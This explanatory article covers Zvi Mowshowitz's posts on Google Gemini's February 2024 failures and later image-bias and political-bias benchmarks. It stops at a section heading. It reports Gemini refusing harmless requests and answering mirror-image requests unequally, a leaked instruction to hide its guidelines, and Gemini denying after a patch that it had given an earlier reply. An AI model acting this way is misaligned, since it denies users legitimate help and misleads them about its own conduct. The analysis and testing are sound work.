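# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Gemini Incident" posts on Google's chatbot failures of February 2024

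## What happened in February 2024 and what the two posts are

"The Gemini Incident" and "The Gemini Incident Continues" are two blog posts by Zvi Mowshowitz about the public failure of Google's chatbot, Gemini, in February 2024. People who asked Gemini for pictures of Vikings, Nazi soldiers or popes got women and people of colour, and people who asked for white subjects often got a scolding instead of a picture. Within two days of the first widely shared examples, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people. Users then tested Gemini's written answers and found lopsided or evasive ones there too. Mowshowitz's central claim, stated most plainly in the second post, is that the main lessons concern how people direct and control AI and have nothing to do with the culture war.

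Mowshowitz writes long weekly roundups of AI news on his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, and copies his posts to LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members have long worried about advanced AI. He thinks AI could kill everyone. He was also fairly happy with Google's AI products. He used Gemini by default for everyday tasks and edited the second post with help from a newer Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

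Mowshowitz published the first post on 22 February, the day of the shutdown, as "Gemini Has a Problem". He later renamed it, but *AI #52*, his roundup of the same week, keeps the old title. In the sequel, published on 27 February, he wrote that Google had not commented on the text answers. Google did comment on them that evening.

Both posts are running commentaries in which Mowshowitz responds to screenshots, remarks and threads he collected from X (formerly Twitter) and adds some tests of his own. Google was patching Gemini as he wrote, so for the second post he tried several of the reported questions and noted which still got the same replies. This material leans towards the absurd because people share absurd screenshots. Mowshowitz knew that a single bad reply might be a fluke, but he argued that if a screenshot with hundreds of thousands of views could not be reproduced, somebody would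 presumably say so. That is a fair check on whether Gemini would ever give such a reply, but it doesn't show how often it did.

### The product and its parts

"Gemini" is the name of both Google's chat app and the large language models behind it, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to respond with text of their own. Google called the app Bard until 8 February 2024, when Hsiao (2024) announced the new name in *Bard becomes Gemini*. Hsiao also announced Gemini Advanced, a version for subscribers that ran the model Ultra 1.0.

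Imagen 2, an image model separate from the language model, generated the pictures. A user typed a request, or prompt, into the chat, and the language model passed a description to Imagen 2. Google's *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2* describes the image model as diffusion-based. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in steps until it has a picture that fits a written description.

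This arrangement lets a company intervene at several points. In prompt rewriting, a language model edits the user's request before passing it to the image model, usually without showing the change. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company to its model, which users normally do not see. Fine-tuning is further training that has a lasting effect on a model's behaviour. A company can delete an instruction in a minute, but to undo fine-tuning it has to train the model again or go back to an older version.

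By default, image models tend to draw the most common version of what the user asks for, so a request for a doctor may produce a series of white men. Under-diversification means failing to vary people's sex or race when the request leaves it open, and over-diversification means varying them when the request rules it out, as with a medieval English king. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines the request, whether or not it gives a reason. Testers check whether a model refuses evenly by using mirror-image requests (also called paired prompts), which are alike except for the side or group they favour.

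### From launch to apology

Google launched image generation in Bard on 1 February, the date on its post *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). The feature was free and worked in English in most countries. Google's main launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, described guardrails against violent, offensive and sexually explicit pictures and filters against pictures of named people. Its announcement about Imagen 2 also reported "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail before its users do.

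The trouble drew wide attention nearly three weeks later, on the evening of Tuesday 20 February. Mowshowitz wrote that some people noticed it then, or decided to mention it more loudly. By Wednesday, people were sharing many examples. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that a former Google engineer complained of how hard it was to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist, others posted pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, and one user proposed a game of trying to get Gemini to produce an image of a Caucasian man. Elon Musk joined in and called Gemini racist.

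Google first responded on Wednesday, writing on X that producing a wide range of people was generally good, because people all over the world use Gemini, but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, promised to keep the variety for open-ended requests and to tune the system further for historical ones. Mowshowitz thought this was perhaps as good a response as anyone could have expected in the circumstances, but "not remotely good enough", because Gemini was also overriding specific requests.

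On Thursday 22 February, Google paused the generation of all images of people. Mowshowitz praised the decision. He wrote that if a system is acting crazy, its owner should shut it down fast and leave it down until confident it is fixed, even if doing so looks stupid.

It is hard to say how widespread the fault was, because nobody outside Google could test for it once the feature was off. Mowshowitz wrote that the model did it repeatedly and reliably, with no trick questions needed. But *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024), a Washington Post story reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, reports that before the Thursday shutdown, Gemini produced white people when a Post reporter asked for a beautiful woman, a handsome man, a social media influencer and an engineer. Both accounts can be right, because the reporter's requests were open-ended and many of the notorious ones named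 a historical role or a race.

Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, apologized on Friday 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, writing that some of the images were inaccurate or even offensive. He blamed tuning for variety that made no exception where variety was wrong, and a model that had grown more cautious than Google intended. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but said he could not promise an end to embarrassing results. That disclaimer disappointed Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators. Ghosh told the Associated Press, in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, that for a company with Google's data, accurate or inoffensive pictures should be "a fairly low bar".

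Mowshowitz reprinted the apology in full in his second post. He liked its stated aim of giving people the pictures they ask for. But he called the explanation highly disingenuous, chiefly because Raghavan did not say how Google could have been unaware that things had gone so far wrong.

### The text answers, the memo and the testing

Over the weekend, attention moved to Gemini's text answers. On 25 February the statistician Nate Silver reproduced one of the offending answers and said that Google should shut Gemini down. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, quoted Silver and judged Gemini's writing as absurd as its pictures. The best-known example was a reply that did not choose between Musk and Hitler when asked which had done society more harm.

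Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on the evening of Tuesday 27 February. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) reproduces the full memo, which Google confirmed. Pichai acknowledged problems with text as well as images, which Raghavan had not done in his apology. He wrote that some replies had offended users and shown bias, and promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more thorough evaluation and red-teaming.

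Mowshowitz went through the memo almost line by line in his next roundup, *AI #53*. He was glad that it covered text responses, but he thought that "offended" and "bias" missed the point. He considered the promised steps good but hard to hold Google to. He wanted a plain principle that Gemini should honour a user's request, even a distasteful one, unless it would do concrete harm to others. He thought Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind (the division that builds the models), had come closer to that in a podcast interview.

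Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 28 February that Gemini's image feature had gone through several internal reviews before launch, but that Google had not tested all the ways it might give unexpected results (relayed in SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix*, 2024). Google co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that "We definitely messed up" and blamed mostly "not thorough testing", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported on 4 March in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement'*. Brin also said that the text model's leftward lean was unintended and not yet explained. He claimed that Gemini was already at least 80% better on the test cases Google had covered.

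Yash Sheth, a former Google engineer, suggested why reviews might miss so much. In a radio report carried by LAist, he said that Google products go through a long period of internal trials, but that the people trying them out are Google employees "in the same bubble". The same report noted that Gemini blocked requests for Nazis but still drew a "1940s German soldier". These accounts are consistent with Google's launch announcements, where the dangers listed were violence, sex and the likenesses of real people. A red team could test thoroughly for those without ever asking for a picture of a Viking. None of the accounts describes a particular test, so it remains unknown whether anyone at Google saw such pictures before 1 February.

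### What Google changed, and when pictures of people returned

In April 2024 Pichai announced a reorganisation in *Building for our AI future*. He moved the Responsible AI teams from Google's research division into Google DeepMind, closer to where engineers build the models, and said that other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety group. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming and broader evaluations, partly so that replies would be "responsive to our users' prompts". These steps closely match the February promises. However, Pichai did not mention the Gemini pictures and presented the reorganisation as a way to work faster, so we can only infer how much of it the incident caused.

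Hassabis had said on 26 February that pictures of people might be back within a few weeks, but Google didn't announce their return until 28 August 2024, along with a new image model, Imagen 3 (SiliconANGLE, *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots*, 2024). Everyone was to get Imagen 3, but only paying customers would get people in their pictures at first, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*. Google's *New in Gemini* offered early access to Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise subscribers, starting in English. It ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable individuals, images of minors, and anything excessively gory, violent or sexual. Google said it had improved its evaluation sets and red-teaming exercises and had written clear product principles, but warned again that not every image would be perfect.

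Mowshowitz thought investors had barely reacted. When trading resumed on Monday 26 February, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, were down 1.5% over five days, a small move compared with their range over the previous year. He told readers not to talk of Google's value evaporating unless it really was. But he did not take the small drop as proof that the incident was harmless, because he thought markets had repeatedly been slow to react to AI news, good or bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a $90 billion selloff but does not give the dates it covers, so the two figures cannot be compared directly.

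### Five reasons to care

Mowshowitz expected some readers to think a few silly pictures didn't matter, and he found that view quite reasonable. The first post includes a list for them, headed "Five Good Reasons This Matters".

Two distinctions help in reading it. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what it is meant to do, and part of the dispute over Gemini is whose intention counts: the user's, that of the team who tuned it, or the company's. AI ethics is the usual label for work on present harms such as bias, while existential safety is work on preventing AI from causing human extinction or slipping out of human control. Mowshowitz insists on keeping those two fields apart. His reasons, in plain words, are these:

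1. People who cannot get harmless requests met by a cautious company will go to a reckless one that permits everything.
2. Google released one of the most capable models of its day in a visibly misaligned state, and the model failed on ordinary requests.
3. If the public comes to see limits on AI as "woke" nonsense, opponents will use that against every limit, including those meant to prevent catastrophe.
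4. Bias and needless refusals are not confined to pictures and can affect Gemini's text answers as well.
5. A company that trains its model to mislead users in some situations is teaching it to deceive, and the deception will not stay where the company wanted it.

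## The image generator: hidden changes to requests and how to repair them

Mowshowitz thought the technical cause of the odd pictures was clearly that Gemini changed people's requests before drawing anything. He was less sure how the changes had become so extreme, or how Google came to release the product in that state.

### How a short request becomes a picture

Many different pictures could satisfy a request such as "generate a banana", so the system has to fill in the missing details. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tried this request on DALL-E 3, the image generator that OpenAI built into ChatGPT. A language model expanded it into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana with glossy skin on a white background, and the image model drew that. The request included none of those details, but nobody would mind them.

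Gemini worked in much the same way:

1. The user types a request.
2. The language model reads it together with the company's hidden instructions. It then either refuses or writes a longer description.
3. The image model draws what the description says.

Most of the trouble with Gemini can be traced to step 2, where a language model can add words that don't belong or refuse a request that it should have passed on. Companies also use this step for other purposes. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removes the names of public figures and describes branded goods in generic terms.

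### Why companies add diversity terms

Image models learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, mostly from the United States and Europe. As The Washington Post explained, they tend to reproduce what people there most often associate with a word. If 60% of the training pictures captioned "doctor" show white men, a model that always produces the most likely picture will draw a white man nearly every time, not 60% of the time.

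Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 young white men in Western business clothes. The rewritten requests did not mention race, sex or age, so those traits came from the image model. The most common picture isn't always of a white person, though. The Post found that another generator, Stable Diffusion XL, drew only non-white people when asked for someone receiving social services, although 63% of American food stamp recipients were white.

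Google's image model leaned toward drawing light-skinned people, as such models usually do. For its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024), Google had Imagen 2 and its successor draw 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. In 71% of Imagen 2's pictures, the person's skin was in the lightest of four bands, and in almost none was it in the darkest. The test did not cover Vikings or popes, but if Imagen 2 mostly drew light-skinned people by default, Gemini's tendency not to show them must have come from something Google added.

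Adding a few words to a request is faster and cheaper than retraining a model on better data, and OpenAI took this approach in July 2022. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique that applied when a request described a person without giving a race or gender, as in "firefighter". After the change, users in OpenAI's evaluation were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that the technique inserted words such as "Black" or "female" into requests without showing users. The technique produced some awkward pictures at first, but OpenAI was then a small company and few people paid attention.

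By October 2023, four months before Google launched its own image feature, OpenAI had warned that automatically rewriting image requests could change their meaning. Early users of DALL-E 3 had mostly got images of white, young and female people, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe a wider range of people. OpenAI reported that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human features to things that weren't human.

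Mowshowitz agreed that the underlying bias needed correcting. He had once asked DALL-E 3 for a picture of executives at a table, half of them women, and could not get one however he worded the request. A company that leaves the bias uncorrected gets failures like this instead of Gemini's.

### Where a blanket rule goes wrong

The following illustration uses invented results. Each request produces four pictures, under two different rules.

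| Request | Unconditional rule: always add a random sex and ethnicity | Context-dependent rule: add them only where the request leaves them open |
|---|---|---|
| "a person walking a dog" | A Black man, an Indian woman, a white woman and an East Asian man, each with a dog | The same four people |
| "a German soldier in 1943" | The same four people in German uniform | Four white men |

The rules give the same result for the dog walker, so a tester who tried only everyday requests would not notice any difference.

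OpenAI's 2022 condition would not have been enough to fix the request for a German soldier in 1943. That request doesn't name a race or a sex, so a rule that checks only for such words would still add some. The rule also has to cover what "German soldier" and "1943" imply.

Gemini's actual instruction may have had the same gap. Conor Grogan, a crypto investor, published what appeared to be its text, which The Guardian's *‘We definitely messed up’* (2024) reproduces. In summary, Gemini was to leave out any mention of children, specify different genders and ethnicities for people wherever the user had not, represent all groups equally, and not reveal these guidelines. The Guardian cautioned that nobody outside Google can be sure the text is accurate, because Gemini could have made it up. The text does resemble an instruction previously revealed for DALL-E, which required a descent and a gender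 for each person in every picture.

If the text is genuine, it explains much of Gemini's behavior. It makes no exception for history, and "equally" goes well beyond a realistic mix. If the person in each picture were drawn at random from five ethnic groups, only a fifth of the people would be white, and about 41% of four-picture batches would include no white person. But the instruction applied only when the user had not specified an ethnicity, so it doesn't explain why Gemini refused explicit requests for a white person.

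Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, suggested to the Post that Google might have been adding ethnic terms to requests at random, or that Gemini might have been drawing, say, ten pictures and showing the four with the darkest skin. The first explanation seems more likely, because sorting can only pick from pictures that the image model has already drawn, and ten unaltered pictures of an American Founding Father would probably all show white men. But one widely shared batch showed a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, another dark-skinned man and an Asian man.

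### What Google explained and what it left out

In its apology, Google gave two causes: Gemini varied the people it drew without making exceptions, and it was so cautious that it treated harmless requests as sensitive. Raghavan agreed that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one, and wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to draw any particular group.

Mowshowitz complained that this did not account for Gemini overriding explicit requests. He thought Google had not admitted what caused the refusals or the habit of showing a range of people everywhere. He has a point about the refusals. A model that is merely overcautious about race should refuse to draw "a Black teacher" as often as "a white veterinarian". By his account, Gemini eagerly drew people of other races but told those who asked for white people that the request was harmful. Raghavan's second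 cause describes that behaviour but does not explain what in the training produced it, or why it affected requests for white people and not the others.

Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by Google's argument that it had to serve users all over the world. He wrote that Gemini had his location and could have used it but did not.

### Serving what the user wants

Many critics blamed the whole field of AI ethics for Gemini's failures. Mitchell, whom Google had fired from the team she founded, argued in an essay for Time that Google had failed to apply the field's lessons and had wrongly treated every request alike. Before building a product, she wrote, a company should work out how people are likely to use and misuse it, and what would serve them in each case. Gemini would then have needed a way to tell whether a user wanted a historical picture or a diverse one, and whether the request was ambiguous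 or malicious.

She gave Google credit for foreseeing that its model would show too many white people. She guessed that the staff best at foreseeing how a model will be used had too little power to do the rest of the work.

Mowshowitz also discussed a thread in which Mitchell set out what such a system would do. It would show history or an idealised "dream world" version of it, depending on which the user wanted. An unspecified request set in the present would get one particular dream world by default. The system would refuse only harmful requests, such as those for deepfakes, and would not treat asking for a particular type of person as harmful. Ideally, the company would correct the training data so that it didn't need to alter requests at all.

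Mowshowitz called this eminently reasonable but saw a large problem with the default, since people will not agree on whose dream world it should reflect. He also denied that Google had tried such an approach and failed. He thought Google had trained Gemini to treat a large class of ordinary requests as harmful and had meant to override what users clearly wanted. He sympathized with Mitchell's point that the people who know how to do this well lacked influence, but answered that a company has to want to do it well.

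The two of them mostly agree on design but agree less on Google's motives. Nobody can determine those motives from the pictures, because a careless instruction would produce the same image of a Viking as a deliberate one.

### Mowshowitz's repair

Ars Technica suggested that Google could stop adding diversity when a request involved a historical subject. That would fix the request for a German soldier, but not the one for a white veterinarian. Mowshowitz proposed a more general fix that relies on the common sense a language model already has, which he thought Google had bypassed with a manual override.

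Mowshowitz's repair starts from the user's unmodified request. The system has the text model estimate how often one would expect to see each of various traits in that situation, then adjusts the picture by whatever formula the company has chosen. For a dog walker, the model might estimate that about half would be women. For a German soldier in 1943, it should estimate that almost none would be, and for "a white veterinarian" that all of them would be white. Mowshowitz hoped this method would automatically cover explicit requests.

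The formula brings back the argument about dream worlds. A text model asked about chief executives will predict mostly men. Even with the repair, someone at the company has to decide whether the images should match that proportion, though the repair usefully separates that decision from the facts.

Mowshowitz suspected that he and one engineer could get this working in a day, with about 99% accuracy and a modest amount of extra computing, if users were not trying to trick it. He thought 99.99% would be incredibly hard if the company also wanted to avoid substantial extra computing and withstand deliberate attempts to get round its rules.

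He did not explain how he reached these figures, but the last errors would be hard to remove because some requests have no agreed right answer. A system can mishandle those requests and still reach 99%. The Post pointed out, for example, that several cardinals then thought to be contenders for pope were Black men from African countries, and that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain.

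Mowshowitz thought 99% reliability was fine for most pictures, but not for deepfakes or sexual images of children, which a generator must never produce. Companies come close to that standard by also refusing many harmless pictures that resemble the forbidden ones, which they can do because the boundaries are fairly clear.

Mowshowitz expected Google to do vastly better than it had in February. But he did not expect that within six months or a year there would be an easy way to avoid silly refusals, people who don't belong in the picture, and a worrying lack of variety all at once.

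### How the repair fares in tests

OpenAI had already measured the effect of an extra query. In its tests for DALL-E 3, better instructions alone raised the score for handling people in requests from 60.8 to 64.0. Passing the request through a second language model as well raised it to between 75 and 77. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so they can't be compared with Mowshowitz's 99%, but they do support his view that a further query helps a lot. He called the cost modest, but to keep the product fast and simple, OpenAI had launched with the set-up that scored 64.0.

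Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested historical requests specifically in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. Their benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 cases, each with a historical event, a group of people who took part, and the races or sexes present according to Wikipedia. They asked DALL-E 3 to draw each group and used software to classify the faces. They then tried two wordings of a diversity prompt and several ways to repair the factual errors it caused. They could not test Gemini because Google had turned off its ability to generate pictures of people.

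The table gives DALL-E 3's accuracy on which racial groups were present.

| What the request included | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity prompt | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity prompt | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Diversity prompt and step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 62.9% |
| Diversity prompt and facts a language model stated from memory | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Diversity prompt and facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

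The blanket instruction lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points, and adding retrieved facts raised it by more than that. The row for facts from memory is closest to Mowshowitz's repair, which also relied on what the text model had already learned. With one wording those facts recovered all of the lost accuracy, and with the other only about half. With reasoning alone, a language model could correctly infer that only men had taken part in an event and then plan how to change that, because the diversity prompt was still in force. Mowshowitz would have dropped the blanket prompt, so his version might do better than these figures suggest. A system that has to get history right should probably look up facts as well.

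None of the scores comes near 99%, but the measure is strict because it checks each of seven racial groups separately in every picture. The software that classifies faces also makes mistakes, and two people who checked 130 of the answer key's entries found about 93% of them correct.

Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) tested for both kinds of failure in *Beyond Overcorrection*. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 20 prompts that leave race and sex open, such as "farmer", 20 that fix the sex, such as "pope", and 20 that fix the race, such as "samurai". They generated 100 images for each prompt. Nearly all the models rarely added traits that didn't fit the prompt, but most showed far too narrow a range of people for the open prompts. Adobe's Firefly was the exception, showing the widest range of people but also adding the most traits that didn't fit.

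They then tried three repairs on Stable Diffusion 3.5. One steered pictures towards random sexes and races regardless of the prompt, and it put people where they did not belong, as Gemini had. The other two asked a language model several times which traits fitted the prompt and took the majority answer. The one that used this answer to rewrite the prompt did best on every measure. This strongly supports Mowshowitz's basic idea, though the prompts were only a few words long and no one was trying to fool the system.

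The paper wrongly names Imagen 3 as the model behind the February 2024 pictures. Gemini was still using Imagen 2 then, so the Imagen results in DivBench are not evidence about what went wrong.

### Google's newer models lean the other way

For Imagen 3, Google's red-teamers added historical inaccuracies to the problems they looked for, and other testers checked for people who did not match the group a user had named or implied. Google reported that the model did what users would expect, but gave no figures. It also found that Imagen 3 still leaned towards lighter skin, with 59% of the people in its profession test in the lightest band.

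*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, February 2026) found a much stronger leaning in a later model. Balestri asked two image generators for photorealistic pictures of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", using each prompt 400 times per generator, or 3,200 pictures in all. Software classified 95.9% of the people from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as white and none as Black. It classified 96.9% of those from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as white.

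For sex, however, Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time, while OpenAI's drew men 70.6% of the time. Balestri suggests that the surplus of women may be an over-correction for a bias towards men in the training data. That is only a guess, but it is a reason not to assume that Google stopped correcting.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, November 2026) compared generated pictures with the American population. The researchers used 150 prompts, divided equally between occupations, places and surnames, and had three models draw 100 pictures for each prompt. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people by 20% for occupations compared with census figures, and it under-represented Black people more than the other two models did. It drew too few Black people wherever their census share was above 5%. Stable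 Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too few white people, so not all image models over-represent them.

Mucher and colleagues had another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sort the faces by race. Its labels agreed with those of two human judges nearly as well as the judges agreed with each other, but it was unreliable for Hispanic people and tended to label some faces Hispanic that the judges called white. If anything, this would make the surplus of white people look smaller than it was.

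Both studies used Google's models outside the Gemini app, so they may have missed whatever instructions the app adds. They also asked for one person at a time, which can affect the results. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 usually gave a mix of skin tones when asked for a group, and less variety when asked for one person. Baum and Villasenor similarly noticed in 2024 that DALL-E 3 often added "diverse" when a request included the words "a group of", but not when it asked for a single person.

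These results support the cautious half of Mowshowitz's forecast. Two years later, images still lacked variety even for the simplest request, a picture of a person. The results provide little evidence about the fault that made Gemini notorious, because neither the February nor the November study included requests for a pope or a German soldier.

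## The text model: refusals, uneven answers and their political cost

Mowshowitz's second post lists many bad written answers from Gemini. He tried several of the requests himself, some on 27 February, and by then some of the replies had changed.

| Request | What users reported | What Mowshowitz found |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for having children | Gemini refused, but would argue against having them | A weak argument, with downsides he had not asked for |
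| Argue that people's rights come from God | Gemini said it could not take sides, but would argue that rights come from a social contract | He mentions no retest |
| Recommend eating more meat | Gemini refused, even for a malnourished country | Still refused on Tuesday morning |
| Write a birthday toast for Jeff Bezos | Gemini refused, but wrote one for Elon Musk | Gemini wrote the toast |
| Say whether Musk's tweets or Hitler did more harm | Gemini said there was no way to tell | Gemini called the comparison deeply offensive |

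### Refusing, taking sides and declining to judge

These examples include three different faults. Gemini refused some harmless requests, helped one side of some arguments but not the other, and wouldn't take a position on some questions with obvious answers.

Mowshowitz thought refusals were relatively harmless because a user who gets one knows it, and can argue, give up or ask somewhere else. He had usually been able to get Gemini to answer just by reasoning with it. But he couldn't see why Google would have Gemini withhold facts that Google Search gives to anyone. For example, Gemini would not tell one user the slogan of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, although Search would.

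Mowshowitz considered unequal treatment the central problem. Gemini would help talk people out of having children but was at best very reluctant to help talk them into it. If it had refused every question about whether to have children, he wrote, that would have been stupid and annoying but not a big deal. He thought the unequal treatment was much worse than a batch of ahistorical pictures. It is also harder to spot, because someone who asks only for the case against children gets a helpful answer and has no reason to suspect that the opposite request would fail.

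Not all of his pairs are closely matched. Gemini advised one user on staking Ethereum but would not advise on mining Bitcoin. Mining uses far more electricity than staking, so a model could treat the two differently without favouring one group of investors. The pair about rights is a better comparison because both requests are for an argument on the same question.

Mowshowitz also worried about false answers. Stratechery listed one in which Gemini called effective accelerationism a violent ideology. The movement wants AI developed as fast as possible. Mowshowitz strongly opposes it and thinks its policies could get everyone killed, but he called Gemini's answer outrageous nonsense.

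### Why "no definitive answer" is an answer

In Nate Silver's version of the Musk question, as NDTV reported it, he asked Gemini who had harmed society more, "Elon tweeting memes or Hitler". Gemini replied that it was not possible to say definitively. Ajit Pai, who led the US communications regulator when it repealed its net neutrality rules, asked how he compared with Hitler, and Gemini's answer was just as uncertain.

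A reply like this implies that the two are close enough for reasonable people to disagree, even though it looks neutral. Mowshowitz argued that choosing not to decide is still a choice. He asked readers to imagine a person who answered every question by saying it was complex and depended on many things.

To test how far the habit went, he had Gemini suggest some exceptions and then asked it about them. It more or less agreed that helping someone in need was right. But when he asked whether telling the truth, another of its own examples, was right or wrong, it called that a complex question.

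Mowshowitz thought it would be somewhat better for the model to say bluntly that it does not make value judgments, offer some considerations, and leave the decision to the user, provided that the company applied this rule to every question, however stupid. After Google's patch, Gemini instead condemned the comparison between Musk and Hitler and denied that it would ever have said anything else. When Mowshowitz quoted the reply Silver had got, Gemini reversed itself and promised an investigation.

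He saw a problem with that patch. Once a model calls one comparison offensive, people will read something into its failure to condemn the next one. Getting the easy questions right therefore makes the hard ones more awkward, and he did not claim to know where to draw the line. Refusing more questions on every side would remove the unequal treatment but make the model less useful.

### Trick questions

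Mowshowitz had some sympathy for Google here. Thousands of people were trying to make Gemini look bad from every direction, and they would quote only its mistakes. He thought some of the answers they mocked were fine.

Mowshowitz's example was the question "is pedophilia wrong?" Gemini distinguished between attraction and action, which he found totally reasonable, but posts seen by millions presented the reply as evidence that Gemini didn't know pedophilia is wrong. A Google spokesperson told Fox News that the answer was "appalling and inappropriate" and that an update would remove it.

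The distinction between attractions and acts is sound, since people can choose their acts but not their attractions. However, the reply Fox News quoted began by calling the question "multifaceted" and too nuanced for a yes or no. Most people who ask it have child abuse in mind, and for them that opening has the same fault as the answer about Hitler. Gemini could have said first that abusing children is wrong, then drawn the same distinction.

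### What a screenshot can establish

Mowshowitz knew that Gemini's refusals varied, and wrote that a tester always has to repeat the request, reword it, and try to persuade the model to see how firm a refusal is. He also argued that an occasional refusal can still be unfair. One user had trouble getting Gemini to write a job listing, and Mowshowitz asked readers to imagine the reaction if it had refused certain mirror-image listings half the time.

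A single pair of screenshots is weak evidence that Gemini treats mirror-image requests unequally, so each request needs to be repeated. If Gemini refused each of two such requests half the time, someone who tried each once would still have a one in four chance of seeing it refuse the first and accept the second.

Suppose a tester makes each request in 10 new chats, and Gemini refuses one of them 5 times and the other never. If the five refusals were spread at random among the 20 chats, all five would fall on a given request in 252 of 15,504 possible arrangements, or 1.6% of the time. Doubling that, because either request could have received all five refusals, gives about 0.03. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, and it makes chance an unlikely explanation.

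Even this result can mislead if people go looking for it. A user who tried 100 pairs that Gemini treated equally could expect up to three results as lopsided as this one, and those are the ones people would post. To test this fairly, a tester has to choose the pairs before anyone sees the answers and report every result.

Mowshowitz challenged readers to get Gemini to refuse the reversed requests when they were worded naturally. The challenge was sensible, but a systematic test would have been better evidence. His first post did link to one attempt to measure Gemini's politics, which found them not so bad overall. He worried that such averages would miss a heavy slant on a few important questions.

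### How companies now test for political slant

Sergey Brin said the problem went beyond Google. According to Quartz, he claimed that any text model, including ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, would say things that "feel far left" if people tested it deeply. Checking that claim means asking several companies' models the same questions.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) does this with pairs of requests that take opposing political sides. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wrote 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine types of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the tested model had refused.

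Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness, at 97%. Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic described the differences among the top four as very small. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases.

Anthropic's test is good evidence that Google's later model treats the two sides of American politics much more evenly than the 2024 screenshots suggested, since Anthropic had no reason to flatter a competitor. But Anthropic tested Gemini without a system prompt, so the score doesn't reflect any instructions Google adds in its app. The test also used short, single requests, mostly about American politics.

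Mowshowitz's worry about averages also still applies to this score. If the pairs are spread evenly, each topic has nine, and a model could fail every pair on four topics and still score 97%.

Grading is also difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that, where the two models differed, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. This is close to the "no definitive answer" fault, and a grader that misses it would overrate an evasive model.

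A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had taken a different approach. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
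- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing without good reason

The scale runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst score among OpenAI's older models was 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI tested only its own models, so Gemini has no score. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's replies show political bias, but that figure is low partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

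Anthropic tested whether a model would argue either side of an issue on request, and Mowshowitz's main complaint about Gemini was that it failed to do this. OpenAI mostly tested whether a model stays balanced when the user's question is slanted. Each company used its own definition of fairness, and Anthropic trains Claude towards the same ideal of even-handedness that it measures.

Outside researchers have instead asked users whether models' answers seem slanted. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, its political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and users trusted those answers more. Asking users avoids relying on a company's definition of fairness, but an accurate answer can still seem slanted to someone who dislikes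 it.

### Treating AI more like search

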